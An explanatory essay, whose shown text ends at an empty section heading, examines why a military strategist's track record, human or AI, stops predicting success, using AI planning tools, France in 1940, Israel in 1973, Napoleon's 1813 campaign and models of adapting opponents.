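# How a Military Strategist's Track Record Goes Out of Date: Adapting Opponents, New Technology and AI

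## What is a strategist's track record, and how can it go out of date?

A military strategist's track record is the known results of the strategist's past decisions, which other people use to judge how well the strategist will do next. A strategist is whoever or whatever chooses how to use armed forces to reach a war's aims, such as a general, a planning staff or an AI system. Governments give large commands to officers who have done well in smaller ones, and Pentagon officials now cite results from one war as they spread AI software to the rest of their forces.

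A strategist's track record goes stale when the conditions behind it change and it no longer predicts performance. The victories in a stale record still happened, and the strategist may have deserved every one of them, but they have become a poor guide to the next fight. Transfer is the extent to which performance against one opponent, or in one era, predicts performance in another.

Soldiers sort the decisions in a war into three levels. Tactics is about winning fights, such as taking a particular hill. Operations links fights into campaigns by deciding which hills to take, in what order and with what supplies, so that the enemy has to give up a province. Strategy uses campaigns to reach political aims, which requires judging whether losing the province will make the enemy government accept terms. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) describes the operational level as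 an interface that turns strategic objectives into tactical actions.

Success at one of these levels is weak evidence about the others. In September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new military command for drones and robots. The project to build it is named after the Battle of Agincourt, where an outnumbered English army beat the French with the longbow in 1415. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, noted that France won the war, which Hegseth had not mentioned. Victory at Agincourt was excellent evidence of an English commander's tactical skill, but little evidence that he knew how to win the Hundred Years' War.

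The same gap appears in the US war on Iran in 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits the Maven Smart System with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Maven is Palantir's software for pooling intelligence and choosing targets faster. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judged that strategic air power had failed yet again in that war, even with AI's help. Both could be right, because Stanley was describing a tactical result and Arquilla a strategic one. Stanley made a similar distinction when he called the Pentagon "really good" at the tactical uses and then listed what it does badly, which is mostly working out today what supplies a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days would need.

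### What AI does in military planning in late 2026

Most AI now used in war sorts intelligence and nominates targets. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift in seconds data that used to take hours or days, and that humans will always decide what to shoot and when, the defense news site DefenseScoop reported. Newer tools go further. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes software built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps on their own.

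People disagree about how much human decisions add to AI targeting. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that officers supposedly review every target before a strike, but reports a growing worry that they will rely too heavily on the system. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). If officers catch and correct the software's mistakes, the track record belongs to both, and the software's own record is unknown. If they approve its choices without scrutiny, the record is close to being the software's alone.

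AI tools also propose courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. In September 2025 the US Air Force gave the same hypothetical problems to software from six companies and to a group of American, Canadian and British operators. The problems included planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. The operators took about 19 minutes, and evaluators judged 48 percent of their plans viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool reached 97 percent, and the tools worked up to 90 percent faster. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge, as saying that humans still make the final decisions.

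That 97 percent is an odd sort of track record because it is a score for proposals, while a commander would want to know about operations won. It also belongs to the best of six tools, whose maker had reworked all the briefing data into a form its software could process. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund added that the organizers had deliberately pushed the human operators outside their normal training, that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can execute.

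Work is also under way at the operational level. Defense One (2025) reported a contract for Thunderforge, a system to help the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe with campaign development and strategic assessment. The US Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* presents COA-GPT, an experimental planner meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. CSET, a security and technology research center at Georgetown University, has studied how AI could speed up ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle air forces use to plan each day's sorties.

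All of this is help for human planners. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI system directing a campaign, although a secret one is possible. In October, a former CIA chief forecast that AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030 (TechSpot, *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030*, 2026), which would still be some way short of running a war. So nobody without access to classified information can yet examine the record of an AI strategist in the full sense. The existing records are narrower, covering targets nominated, plans graded and simulated battles.

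### A planner with 18 successes in 20

No real case is available, so this example is invented. Suppose an army uses an AI planner against one enemy for twenty months. Each month the planner receives the latest intelligence and proposes one operation, such as a strike on the supply route behind part of the front. The commander sets the aim beforehand, for example to cut deliveries by half for a week. The army carries out the plan as proposed, and an officer from outside the planning staff marks it as a success or a failure. After twenty months the planner has 18 successes, and nobody has changed the software in that time. The commander now wants to know how far to trust the plan for month 21.

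The obvious answer is 90 percent. Even if nothing at all has changed, twenty results are not many, and by a standard statistical calculation they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. That uncertainty comes from the small number of trials, and more months of the same war would shrink it. Staleness is a separate problem, which more months of the same war would not cure, and it can affect a record of any length. (How much an operation from month 2 should count beside one from month 20 is a further calculation.)

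The 90 percent is an estimate of p(S, O, T), the chance that strategist S succeeds against opponent O when the two sides have technology T. The twenty operations are evidence about p for the planner, enemy and weapons involved in them, but the commander needs p for the planner, enemy and weapons of month 21. These are the same quantity only if S, O and T have not changed, and the more any of them has changed, the weaker the 18 successes are as evidence. The formula is a simplification, because other conditions matter too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine language models on 136 tactical scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945 and found that the models made much worse decisions in difficult terrain and when one side heavily outnumbered the other.

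How good a plan is depends on O. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 50 synthetic scenarios, holding the plan of one side, BLUE, fixed in each while varying how the other side, RED, replied. When RED replied with a single randomly generated plan, BLUE won 46 of the 50 simulated fights (92 percent). When RED drew eight plans and used the one with the highest quality score, BLUE won 41 (82 percent) with the same plans as before. A separate measure of BLUE's advantage also fell as RED considered more replies, from .516 with one to .479 with sixteen.

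The size of that drop means little for real wars. The scenarios came from five templates, a simplified formula decided the fights, and both sides' plans came from simple random sampling. A drop was also nearly guaranteed, since the best of eight plans will on average score higher than one picked at random. Still, a record of 46 wins in 50 looks a lot like the earlier record of 18 in 20, and five of those 46 wins depended on the opponent not searching very hard for a better plan.

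### Three causes of a stale record

**The opponent behaves differently with the same means.** In the example, the enemy might start moving its trucks at night, split its convoys into smaller groups, or leave decoys on the old route. Both sides have the same equipment as before and the roads are the same, but a plan of the kind that worked in month 5 now hits an empty road. The planner's successes may well have prompted the change, because the enemy learns something about how the planner works from every successful strike.

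**Technology changes what the means can do.** The standard recent example is drones in Ukraine, described in *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026). A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, so Russian jamming could defeat it. In 2024 Ukraine fitted drones with image-recognition software. The operator steers the drone while it is outside jamming range, then hands control to the software, which locks onto a patch of pixels in the camera image and follows it to the target without a radio signal. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage by controlling drones through fiber-optic cable, which jamming can't disrupt either. Grossman and Goldman expected the contest to change again before their article was published.

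Now suppose that the planner's 18 successes all relied on jamming the enemy's drones for an hour during the strike. Once the enemy controls its drones through a cable, the jamming no longer works and the plans fail, even if the enemy's commanders keep making the same decisions as before.

In practice these two causes overlap, since somebody on the enemy side has to choose to buy the cable and work out how to use it. A rough test is whether the enemy could have done the new thing in month 1 with the equipment it had then. If it could, its behavior has changed, and the commander should look next at its new habits. If it couldn't, the technology has changed, and the commander should look next at the planner's assumptions about what each weapon can do.

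**The strategist itself changes.** This is usually obvious with people. When a general retires, nobody credits the successor with the old victories, though a headquarters or staff college can keep its reputation for years after the people who earned it have left. The change is easier to miss with software because a product tends to keep its name. Stanley told Harper's conference audience that his office develops Maven's algorithms and pushes them out, and that the operational community then reworks the process to improve it. The 38 days over Iran are therefore evidence about the versions in use at the time.

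Small technical changes can greatly affect a model's performance. Li and colleagues stored the internal numbers of the models they tested at much lower precision, a common way to fit a model onto the less powerful computers that troops can carry. Performance fell so far that they called the degradation catastrophic. A buyer who fielded a compressed model based on the full model's scores would be relying on the record of a different model.

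A track record can also go out of date because the strategist has to be replaced. *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust*, a short item on the news aggregator Briefly, reports that US Indo-Pacific Command had concentrated its work on Anthropic's AI and then found the model unavailable. Any confidence its staff had in that model did not automatically carry over to the replacement. The new model might be better, but the old one's record isn't evidence either way. The same is true of an AI planner after retraining, even if the retraining was meant to keep it up to date.

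### Why a planner that forgets nothing can still have a stale record

A human strategist's skill changes over time, because generals tire, age and forget, but also learn. When a general's results get worse, an observer can't easily tell whether the general has declined or the war has changed.

An AI model's skill is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. Unless someone alters them after training stops, the weights in month 21 are exactly those of month 1. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense, meaning that the best tools retained all of a briefing of about 20 pages while stressed humans misremembered theirs. With fixed weights, the remark also holds over months. But the only new information an AI planner gets is what its users put into each month's intelligence, and it turns that intelligence into plans the same way every time. If the reports mention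 night convoys, it may well plan for them. If the enemy has found a trick that nothing in the model's training prepared it for, it will keep falling for the trick.

Grossman and Goldman count the artillery firing tables of the American Civil War as models, built on paper from the results of test shots. A gunner can trust such a table as long as he uses the same gun and powder as in the tests. If he switches to a stronger powder, his shot will go over the target, even though the table is still correct for the original powder. An AI planner is already slightly out of date on its first day of use, because training a large language model takes months. Grossman and Goldman point out that many of these models are out of date about current events for this reason.

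A commander could therefore be misled by rerunning the planner on the intelligence from the first twenty months to see whether it is still as good as it was. It would produce much the same plans as before, and against the enemy of those months they would succeed about 18 times in 20. The check would give the same result in month 40, whatever the enemy had done in the meantime.

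## Do generals really prepare for the last war?

The best-known warning about stale military success is the proverb that generals always prepare for the last war. People mostly quote it about France in 1940, but it is about twenty years older. O'Toole (2026), in *Proverb Origin*, traced it to November 1919, when the British journalist Robert Blatchford wrote that the ordinary statesman or military man is obsessed by bygone ideas and "always prepares for the last war." Generals were not yet the usual target. An Illinois newspaper used the line in 1923 about visiting European statesmen, and another writer used it in 1927 about people who wanted a huge fleet. The version about generals turns up in 1930. By 1934 a marketing journal called the saying "rather common" among critics of the military, according to Popik, in *“Generals always fight the last war” (“Economists fight the last depression”)*.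 In 1936 the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart complained that war offices prepared "for the war before the last," a line Goranson (2007), in *Generals are always fighting the last war*, found in the Washington Post.

The phrase "fighting the last war" became popular around 1940 as an explanation of the Allied defeat in France, according to a search of scanned books reported in *Did Churchill say generals are always prepared to fight the last war*, a question on an internet forum. People often credit Churchill with coining it, but nobody seems to have found evidence that he did. Lighter (2007) noted that in 1948 Churchill called it a joke that people in Britain told about the War Office. By then, economists and bankers had borrowed it to mock each other.

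Critics of generals already knew the proverb before 1940, and the French defeat that year looked like a perfect example of it. Since the proverb didn't come from studying that defeat, there is reason to check how well the example fits.

### France, 1918 to 1940

The men who ran the French army between the wars had an excellent record, since they had won the First World War. They had also learned from August 1914, when French infantry attacked in masses without reconnaissance or artillery support and died in enormous numbers. By 1918 the army relied on artillery to do most of the destruction. Marshal Philippe Pétain, the hero of the battle of Verdun, summed up the lesson as "The cannon conquers, the infantry occupies," which Ng quotes in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*. Verdun had also shown that a few men in a strong fort could hold up an attacker for a long time.

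This led to a doctrine called methodical battle. Commanders planned an attack as a series of short advances. The infantry, supported by tanks, moved to a set line by a set time and waited there for orders and artillery before moving on. Senior headquarters kept control of the heavy guns. If the enemy broke through, reserves would seal off the gap before counterattacking. A battle run at this pace doesn't need flexible communications, and the French army spent only 0.15 percent of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939, according to the Small Wars Journal.

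France also had practical reasons for caution. So many men had died and so few children had been born during the First World War that the groups reaching military age in the late 1930s were about half their normal size. Parliament cut conscription to one year in 1928 and restored the second year only in 1935. The generals wanted a way of fighting that half-trained men could follow without wasting their lives.

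The Maginot Line, a belt of forts and bunkers along the German border, followed the same reasoning. It would shield France while the reservists mobilized and push any German attack north into Belgium, where the best French troops could meet it. By Ng's account it did both. It cost about 5.3 billion francs, which was modest next to the 14 billion the government approved for new arms in 1936 alone. But the army kept too many troops there. In 1940, 36 French divisions on the line faced about 19 German ones.

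General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, planned to rush his strongest forces into Belgium as soon as Germany attacked. During the winter of 1939–40 he added his mobile reserve, the Seventh Army, to this advance to link up with the Dutch. He left the wooded Ardennes hills, which French planners thought tanks could not get through, to some of his weakest divisions. The Germans attacked on May 10, 1940. The French moved north as planned, while the main German armored force came through the Ardennes, crossed the river Meuse at Sedan and drove to the Channel, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. France had no mobile reserve left to stop this force. French armored divisions counterattacked, but they were spread out and short of fuel, and few of their tanks had radios. France signed an armistice in June.

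A shortage of tanks doesn't explain this. Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (1974), counted roughly 2,430 on each side, while Ng gives the French 3,254 at the front against about 2,500 for the Germans. Germany concentrated its tanks in ten armored divisions, while France had about 1,000 in comparable formations and spread the rest among the infantry.

Several parts of the French story don't fit the idea that generals prepare for the last war. Doughty explained it that way in 1974, when he wrote that the French had "learned too well the lessons of the First World War," and the US War Department's *The German Armored Army* had offered much the same explanation during the Second World War. But when Charles de Gaulle proposed an armored force of 100,000 professional soldiers in 1934, he lost the argument largely for political reasons, as Doughty himself shows. Many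 French politicians feared that a professional army would threaten the republic or start wars, and the debate about tanks became a debate about those fears. Not all French officers clung to the old doctrine, either. Passmore's *Au contact* (2026) describes a long dispute over how much initiative to give small units, and a 1936 revision of the regulations that moved some way toward initiative and maneuver. The breakthrough on the Meuse also set Germany's best units against France's worst-trained and worst-equipped ones. In the tank battles at Hannut and Gembloux in Belgium, French mechanized divisions inflicted about as much damage as they took.

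The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The seeds of disaster* (2019), a review of Doughty's later book, puts it better by saying that the French were rooted in the battles of 1918 but were not trying to repeat them. The most important assumption they carried over was probably that they would have time to seal a gap in their defenses. In 1935 General Eugène Debeney, a former chief of staff, predicted that tanks attacking on their own would produce a brilliant communiqué at the outset and "a useless S.O.S." a few days later. That was a fair description of 1918, when German assault troops broke into the French defenses and wore themselves out there. By 1940 the French no longer had that time, because the Germans had massed their tanks and could direct them faster than the French could react. Gamelin made this far worse by sending away his reserve, which would have been a mistake in any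 era.

### Israel, 1967 to 1973

Israel is the stronger case for the proverb. On the morning of June 5, 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed the air forces of Egypt and Syria in a little over four hours, hitting most of the planes on the ground. Israeli tanks, often with hardly any infantry, then crossed the Sinai desert to the Suez Canal. Israel beat Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. It had 983 dead, while Egypt had over 10,000 casualties and lost 85 percent of its air force. Gawrych, in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1996), credits the victory to good intelligence, the air force and the tanks.

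The Israelis then relied on the same three things. By 1973 more than half the defense budget went to the air force. The army converted infantry brigades into tank brigades and neglected its artillery because it expected aircraft to do the artillery's job. The head of military intelligence promised 48 hours' warning of any Arab attack, and every war plan relied on it. Intelligence officers assumed that Egypt would not start a major war until its air force could challenge Israel's.

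That last assumption was reasonable for another war like 1967, and most of Egypt's senior officers shared it. In January 1972 the war minister, General Muhammad Sadiq, told President Anwar Sadat that only a major campaign to retake Sinai made sense, and that Egypt lacked the air power for one. The army estimated that crossing the canal alone would cause 17,000 casualties. Sadat wanted a smaller war, in which his army would cross the canal, hold a strip of the far bank and inflict losses. He wanted the shock to force Israel and the United States to negotiate. He fired Sadiq in October 1972.

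Egypt planned to advance only eight to ten kilometers, so its army could stay under the cover of missiles on its own side of the canal, and Egypt no longer needed to win in the air. It built one of the densest air defense systems ever. To counter Israeli tanks, it gave the first wave of infantry large numbers of anti-tank weapons, including the Sagger, a missile that a soldier steers to its target through a wire. According to HistoryNet, one Israeli major general boasted that he could wipe out a hill full of Arab paratroopers armed with Saggers using only two tanks.

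*The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a 1975 CIA study declassified in 2012, describes Israel's tank losses in Sinai. Israel had 293 tanks there when Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, 1973, and about half were out of action within 36 hours. Their commanders had sent them without infantry to rescue the garrisons along the Suez Canal, because the experience of 1967 suggested that tanks alone could beat infantry. On October 8 an Israeli tank battalion charged into an ambush and lost nearly all its tanks. By October 9 Israel had put about 700 tanks into Sinai, of which only 300 were working, though many of the others needed only maintenance or repair.

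Within days, the Israelis changed their methods. They told one tank in each formation to watch for missile launches and warn the others. They found that firing at the launch point could distract the soldier steering the missile. The best change was going back to teams in which infantry and tanks protected each other. When the Egyptians tried to push deeper into Sinai on October 14, they reportedly lost 200 tanks in a day. The Israelis crossed the canal the following night, and by the ceasefire they had cut off Egypt's Third Army. Sadat still got much of what he wanted, because Israel later signed a peace treaty promising to return all of Sinai.

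The CIA's figures also undermine the simple version of this story, in which new missiles beat old tanks. At least 75 percent of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war had been hit by other tanks. Israel lost aircraft at a lower rate than in 1967, and Egyptian and Syrian air defenses worked mainly by disrupting attacks. The tank figure covers the whole war, including huge tank battles near the Israeli crossing point, so missiles may have mattered more in the first three days. Even so, the Israelis' expectations probably did them as much harm as the Sagger missile did.

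The Arab commanders also misread their defeat in 1967. They blamed it on the Israeli air force alone and concluded that their ground forces could fight on acceptable terms if they could neutralize it. They then put far more effort into air defense than into fixing their armies, which the CIA judged tough on defense but poorly led on offense. The battle of October 14 fits that judgment. Losing the last war made Egypt keener to change, and Sadat's plan was much better suited to the next one, but his side still misunderstood why it had lost.

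### Objections to the proverb

Armies have also failed by paying too little attention to a recent war. Jonathan Bailey, a historian and retired British general, called this the "pathology of lessons learned" in a 2006 study of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. An essay for West Point's Modern War Institute revisits his study. Foreign observers of the Russo-Japanese War saw trenches, machine guns and indirect fire, in which gunners behind cover shell targets they can't see. They published nearly every tactical lesson that would matter in 1914, but their armies mostly ignored these lessons.

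In Britain, younger officers argued for indirect fire, but senior officers thought it a less honorable way to fight and overruled them. Colonel John Headlam played a key part in blocking it. By August 26, 1914, he was a brigadier general commanding a division's artillery at Le Cateau, where he placed his guns in the open, 50 to 200 meters from the infantry's front line. Two battery commanders moved their guns to cover, and he ordered them back. The British lost the battle after eight hours of bombardment. Headlam later wrote the official history of the artillery for the period, where he said only that indirect fire had been impractical before 1914. He did, however, help to modernize British gunnery in 1915.

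The proverb is very hard to refute if "the last war" can mean any earlier war, because almost any defeated general can be accused of attachment to one. Headlam had served with distinction in South Africa, so a defender of the proverb could argue, perhaps correctly, that he was loyal to that war and ignored a more recent one that Britain hadn't fought in.

Brian Linn, a historian of the US Army, raises a different problem. "What version of the last war are they preparing to fight?" he asked in an interview with Stars and Stripes. He sorts American planners into three types. Guardians treat war as engineering, in which the side with the right plan wins if it follows the plan. Heroes think courage and morale decide wars, and they are the most willing to improvise. Managers want to mobilize the whole nation behind a huge, well-equipped army. The three types will draw different lessons from the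 same war, much as people did in both cases above. French officers who admired the German assault troops of 1918 could point to their effectiveness, while Pétain, who disliked elite units, could point out that the assault troops had exhausted themselves against ordinary French divisions.

Preparing for the last war is sometimes correct. American Heritage's *Fighting The Last War, and the Next One*, an essay from October 2001, argues that the lessons of one war usually hold for the next when technology is stable, as it was in the long age of black powder and sailing ships. Marlborough and Wellington fought the last war very well, though the essay makes an exception of Napoleon's opponents. On this view, preparing for the last war became a famous blunder only in the past century and a half, when weapons began to change quickly. That fits the date of the proverb, but other things can change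 besides technology. The same essay suggested that the United States could conquer a hostile state and set up a new government there, as it had in 1945, though probably with less success this time. American forces drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan that autumn with far better weapons than the Taliban had, but the Taliban took the country back in 2021.

The most damaging objection to the claim that generals prepare for the last war is that it relies on hindsight. Linn and Donlon (2023) call it "future-war-itis" when people work backward from a war's result to decide which side had prepared properly. Before the war, nobody knows who the enemy will be, where the fighting will happen or who will command, so choices that look foolish afterward may have been sensible at the time. One of their examples is the comparison of German blitzkrieg with the Maginot Line.

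Hindsight also distorts the count, because people rarely quote the proverb about winners. Suppose there have been 50 wars, each with one winner and one loser, and 80 percent of all armies entered their war with much the same methods as in the previous one. If old methods made no difference to the outcome, about 40 of the 50 losers would have used them, and so would about 40 of the 50 winners. Anyone who studied only the losers would find the proverb confirmed four times out of five. Passmore, drawing on the historian Philippe Garraud, makes the related point that France's methodical battle was close to the way the American, British and Soviet armies later won, with heavy artillery and infantry supported by tanks.

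Israel had less excuse than France for not foreseeing how its opponent would fight. In 1969 Muhammad Heikal, a close confidant of President Nasser, argued in the Cairo newspaper al-Ahram that Egypt did not need to win a war. Forcing the Israeli army back a few kilometers, he wrote, would destroy the belief that Israel was invincible and change American policy. Sadat attempted something close to this four years later. Egypt's missile buildup was also public knowledge. But only in hindsight does Heikal's article stand out from everything else that Egyptians wrote in those years, and Sadat's own war minister thought the idea was hopeless.

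### What an old victory is evidence of

Generals do not always prepare for the last war, and when they do, it often works. The proverb also explains 1940 poorly, because a bad deployment caused much of the damage. But it is right that after a victory, people are tempted to strengthen whatever seemed to win it and to neglect everything else. Israel's infantry and artillery, for example, were weak in 1973 because they had not seemed to matter in 1967.

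A quick, decisive victory is especially easy to overrate. Israel's record in the Six Day War was very impressive, but it covered only six days of fighting. Israeli pilots never faced a dense belt of modern missiles, and unsupported Israeli tanks never faced determined infantry with guided weapons. There were therefore no failures against these threats in the record, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that they were not dangerous.

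Parts of the record did hold up. The CIA credited the training of Israeli troops with saving the situation in the first days, when mobilization was chaotic. In the battles near the canal, small-unit leadership and tank gunnery were as good as one would expect from the 1967 victory. But it was no longer safe to assume that warning would come, that aircraft could replace artillery or that tanks could fight alone. Each assumption depended on how the Arab armies had behaved or been equipped in 1967, and Egypt had six years to change both.

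## Why does success lead opponents to change?

Egypt rebuilt its way of fighting after 1967 because Israel had just beaten it. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, gave the general reason in *On War*. He wrote that a commander acts "against a living and reacting force," whereas a craftsman works on dead material and an artist works on minds and feelings that are alive but yield to him. Clausewitz thought that people who looked for fixed laws of war, like the laws of dead matter, were bound to keep making mistakes.

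An engineer who has built 18 sound bridges out of 20 can expect the next river to behave much like the earlier ones, but a commander who has won 18 battles out of 20 can't expect the same of the next enemy, partly because that enemy has heard about the victories. Clausewitz wrote that commanders size up the opposing general by his reputation, age and experience, and plan accordingly. The track record that a government uses to decide how far to trust its general therefore also helps the enemy decide how to fight him.

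### Luttwak's argument

Edward Luttwak, an American strategist, built a theory of war on this reaction. In a talk about his best-known book, *Strategy*, Luttwak (2002) contrasted war with business. A company with a good product can usually grow by doing more of the same, he said, but an army that wins and carries on will reach what he calls a culminating point and then collapse, "because your very victory evokes reactions." Neutral countries start to worry that they are next, and the defeated enemy finds new allies.

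Luttwak sees the same thing happening with weapons. He imagined an anti-tank weapon that no countermeasure could defeat, and concluded that enemies would stop using tanks. The weapon would keep its perfect record but have no targets left. When a weapon can be countered, enemies develop countermeasures instead. Defense.info's *The Logic of War and Peace* (2020), a review of the book, summarizes his view that a new technology gives only a brief advantage, while less remarkable equipment keeps its modest usefulness for longer.

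An invented example shows why that might happen. Suppose an army has two weapons, one that destroys 100 enemy trucks a month and one that destroys 10. For the price of 20 trucks a month, the enemy could buy a countermeasure to either weapon that halves its losses. Against the stronger weapon the countermeasure saves 50 trucks a month, so the enemy buys it. Against the weaker one it would save only 5, so the enemy accepts the losses. A year later the weak weapon's record is still accurate, but the strong weapon destroys only 50 trucks a month, half what its record shows.

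The strong weapon is still five times as useful, though. Luttwak claims that a course of action in war tends to evolve into its opposite unless something outside the contest intervenes, which is more than the example supports. For that to happen, the enemy's reaction has to hurt the winner more than the success helped. It sometimes does, but the fact that the enemy reacted doesn't prove it.

A worse option can also become the better one because the opponent doesn't expect it. Reason's *The Paradoxes of War*, another review of Luttwak, describes how armies achieve surprise by choosing a harder method, such as attacking at night or taking a difficult road, and lose some fighting power as a result. The German route through the Ardennes in 1940 was bad for tanks, so the French had guarded it lightly.

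### How the allies planned around Napoleon

The rulers who opposed Napoleon in 1813 shaped their whole campaign around his reputation. He had beaten Austria and Russia at Austerlitz in 1805 and Prussia at Jena in 1806. In 1812 he invaded Russia with almost 600,000 men and lost more than two-thirds of them, but he rebuilt his army and beat the Russians and Prussians at Lützen and Bautzen in May 1813. The two sides then agreed to an armistice that lasted until mid-August.

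During the armistice, on July 9, the Russian tsar and the Prussian king met Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte at Trachenberg in Silesia. Bernadotte had been one of Napoleon's marshals and was now crown prince of Sweden. *From Berlin to Leipzig* (Leggiere, 2003) describes the plan they made over three days of talks. The allies would form three armies in a wide arc around the French in Saxony. The Austrian Prince Schwarzenberg would command 220,000 men in Bohemia, Bernadotte 120,000 in the north, and the Prussian general Blücher 75,000 in Silesia. If Napoleon attacked one of these armies in person, it would retreat while the other two attacked his flanks and supply lines. The allies would fight only detached forces commanded by his subordinates.

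The first version was bolder than this. According to History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*, the armies were to advance toward Napoleon and target his army, whereas earlier opponents had often targeted a place. The Austrians, who were about to join the war, insisted that all three armies avoid battle with him, and Russia and Prussia agreed on July 19. Several people, including Bernadotte, later claimed credit for the plan.

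The plan worked much as the allies had hoped. They beat Marshal Oudinot at Grossbeeren on August 23, Marshal Macdonald at the Katzbach on August 26 and General Vandamme at Kulm on August 30, and routed Marshal Ney at Dennewitz on September 6. They also accidentally tested the plan's main assumption. The plan had not allowed for Napoleon delaying his attack, and when he did, the Army of Bohemia risked an offensive of its own. Napoleon met it at Dresden on August 26 and 27 and came closer to a decisive victory than anywhere else in the war. In October the allies dropped the plan. At Blücher's urging they brought their three armies together and fought Napoleon at Leipzig, where they heavily outnumbered him. It was the only battle he lost in that war, but it ended his control of Germany.

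Napoleon's record was still a good guide to what would happen if a single allied army fought him in person, as his victory at Dresden confirmed. The allies made the record much less useful by refusing him most of those fights. An enemy can influence which kinds of battle a strategist fights, so a strategist can remain as good as ever at a kind that no longer happens. The allies also saw that the victories were due to Napoleon and not to the French army in general. Anyone who had credited the army with Austerlitz would have expected Oudinot and Ney to do better than they did.

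The plan only partly explains the allies' success. Leggiere blames Napoleon for repeatedly sending large forces under ineffective commanders to capture Berlin, against his own principle of concentrating on destroying the main enemy army. Napoleon admitted that the Prussians had improved since 1806, and after Lützen he remarked that "these animals have learned something," but he refused to believe that they could match his troops. He too was relying on an outdated record, the Prussians' collapse at Jena.

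Luttwak's claim that victories unite other countries against the victor explains why so many countries wanted to join the coalition that beat Napoleon in 1813, but not why they waited until then. Leggiere notes that Napoleon had never before faced the combined efforts of the other European powers, and years of French domination had given Prussia and Austria good reasons to want him gone. But Prussia had already fought him alone in 1806, soon after his greatest victory, and lost. The coalition came together after his disaster in Russia, when he looked beatable.

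### The Red Queen

Napoleon largely kept to his methods while his enemies changed theirs. When both sides keep changing, each new measure by one side gives the other a reason to respond with a new one of its own. Biologists call this Red Queen dynamics, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place."

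The biologist Leigh Van Valen named the idea in 1973. He had found in the fossil record that, within a group of similar organisms, those that had already survived for a long time were about as likely to die out as newer ones. He proposed that a species' predators, prey and competitors also keep evolving, so its improvements never make it permanently safe. Paleontologists have since disputed how general the pattern is. Where it holds, a species' long survival is no evidence that it will outlast a newer one.

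The idea spread well beyond biology, and the sociologist William Barnett later used it to study competing firms. In war it means that a side can improve every year and win no more often than before. It also means that a side that stops improving, like an AI planner with fixed weights, will start to lose even if it performs as well as it used to.

### A formula for attacks in Afghanistan and Iraq

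The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues tried to express the Red Queen idea as a formula for insurgent attacks in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran et al., 2011). They took the dates of coalition military deaths from the website iCasualties, from 2001 for Afghanistan and 2003 for Iraq to summer 2010. For each province, they measured the gaps between "fatal days," when insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier.

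They found that the gaps roughly follow a progress curve, which researchers had used to describe how factories and surgical teams get faster with practice:

τ_n = τ_1·n^(−b)

Here τ_1 is the gap between the first two fatal days, τ_n is the nth gap, and b measures how quickly the gaps change. The gaps stay the same if b is zero, grow if b is negative, and shrink if b is positive, which means fatal days become more frequent.

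The surprising part was a link between b and τ_1. Across the provinces with enough data, the values lay close to a straight line:

b = 0.91·log10(τ_1) − 1.25

The fit was tight, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. It makes a forecast possible from only two events. Suppose a quiet province has its first two fatal days 100 days apart. The base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2, so b is 0.91 × 2 − 1.25, or 0.57. The tenth gap should then be 100 × 10^(−0.57), which is about 27 days. The same arithmetic for other starting points gives this:

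| First gap | b | 10th gap | 50th gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | −0.07 | 23 days | 26 days |
| 100 days | 0.57 | 27 days | 11 days |
| 1,000 days | 1.48 | 33 days | 3 days |

By this formula, the provinces that begin most quietly become the most dangerous. Johnson and colleagues tested it on Kandahar, Kabul and Farah, fitting the line for each province without that province's data. They described the agreement over several years as surprisingly good, and said that even their worst forecast elsewhere had the right order of magnitude. As the count rose, the real attacks generally came somewhat later than forecast, which they took as a sign that the coalition was getting better at disrupting the insurgents.

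Some of the link that Johnson and colleagues found between the slope and the starting value could come from the fitting and not from the insurgents, because they took both from the fitted lines. In the table, all three provinces have similar gaps around the tenth because every curve that obeys the fit exactly passes through the same point, a gap of about 24 days near the 13th. Suppose the real provinces had broadly similar gaps in the middle of their series, with a lot of random scatter. A fitted line that happened to slope down more steeply would then have to start higher.

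### Why a coin toss might explain it

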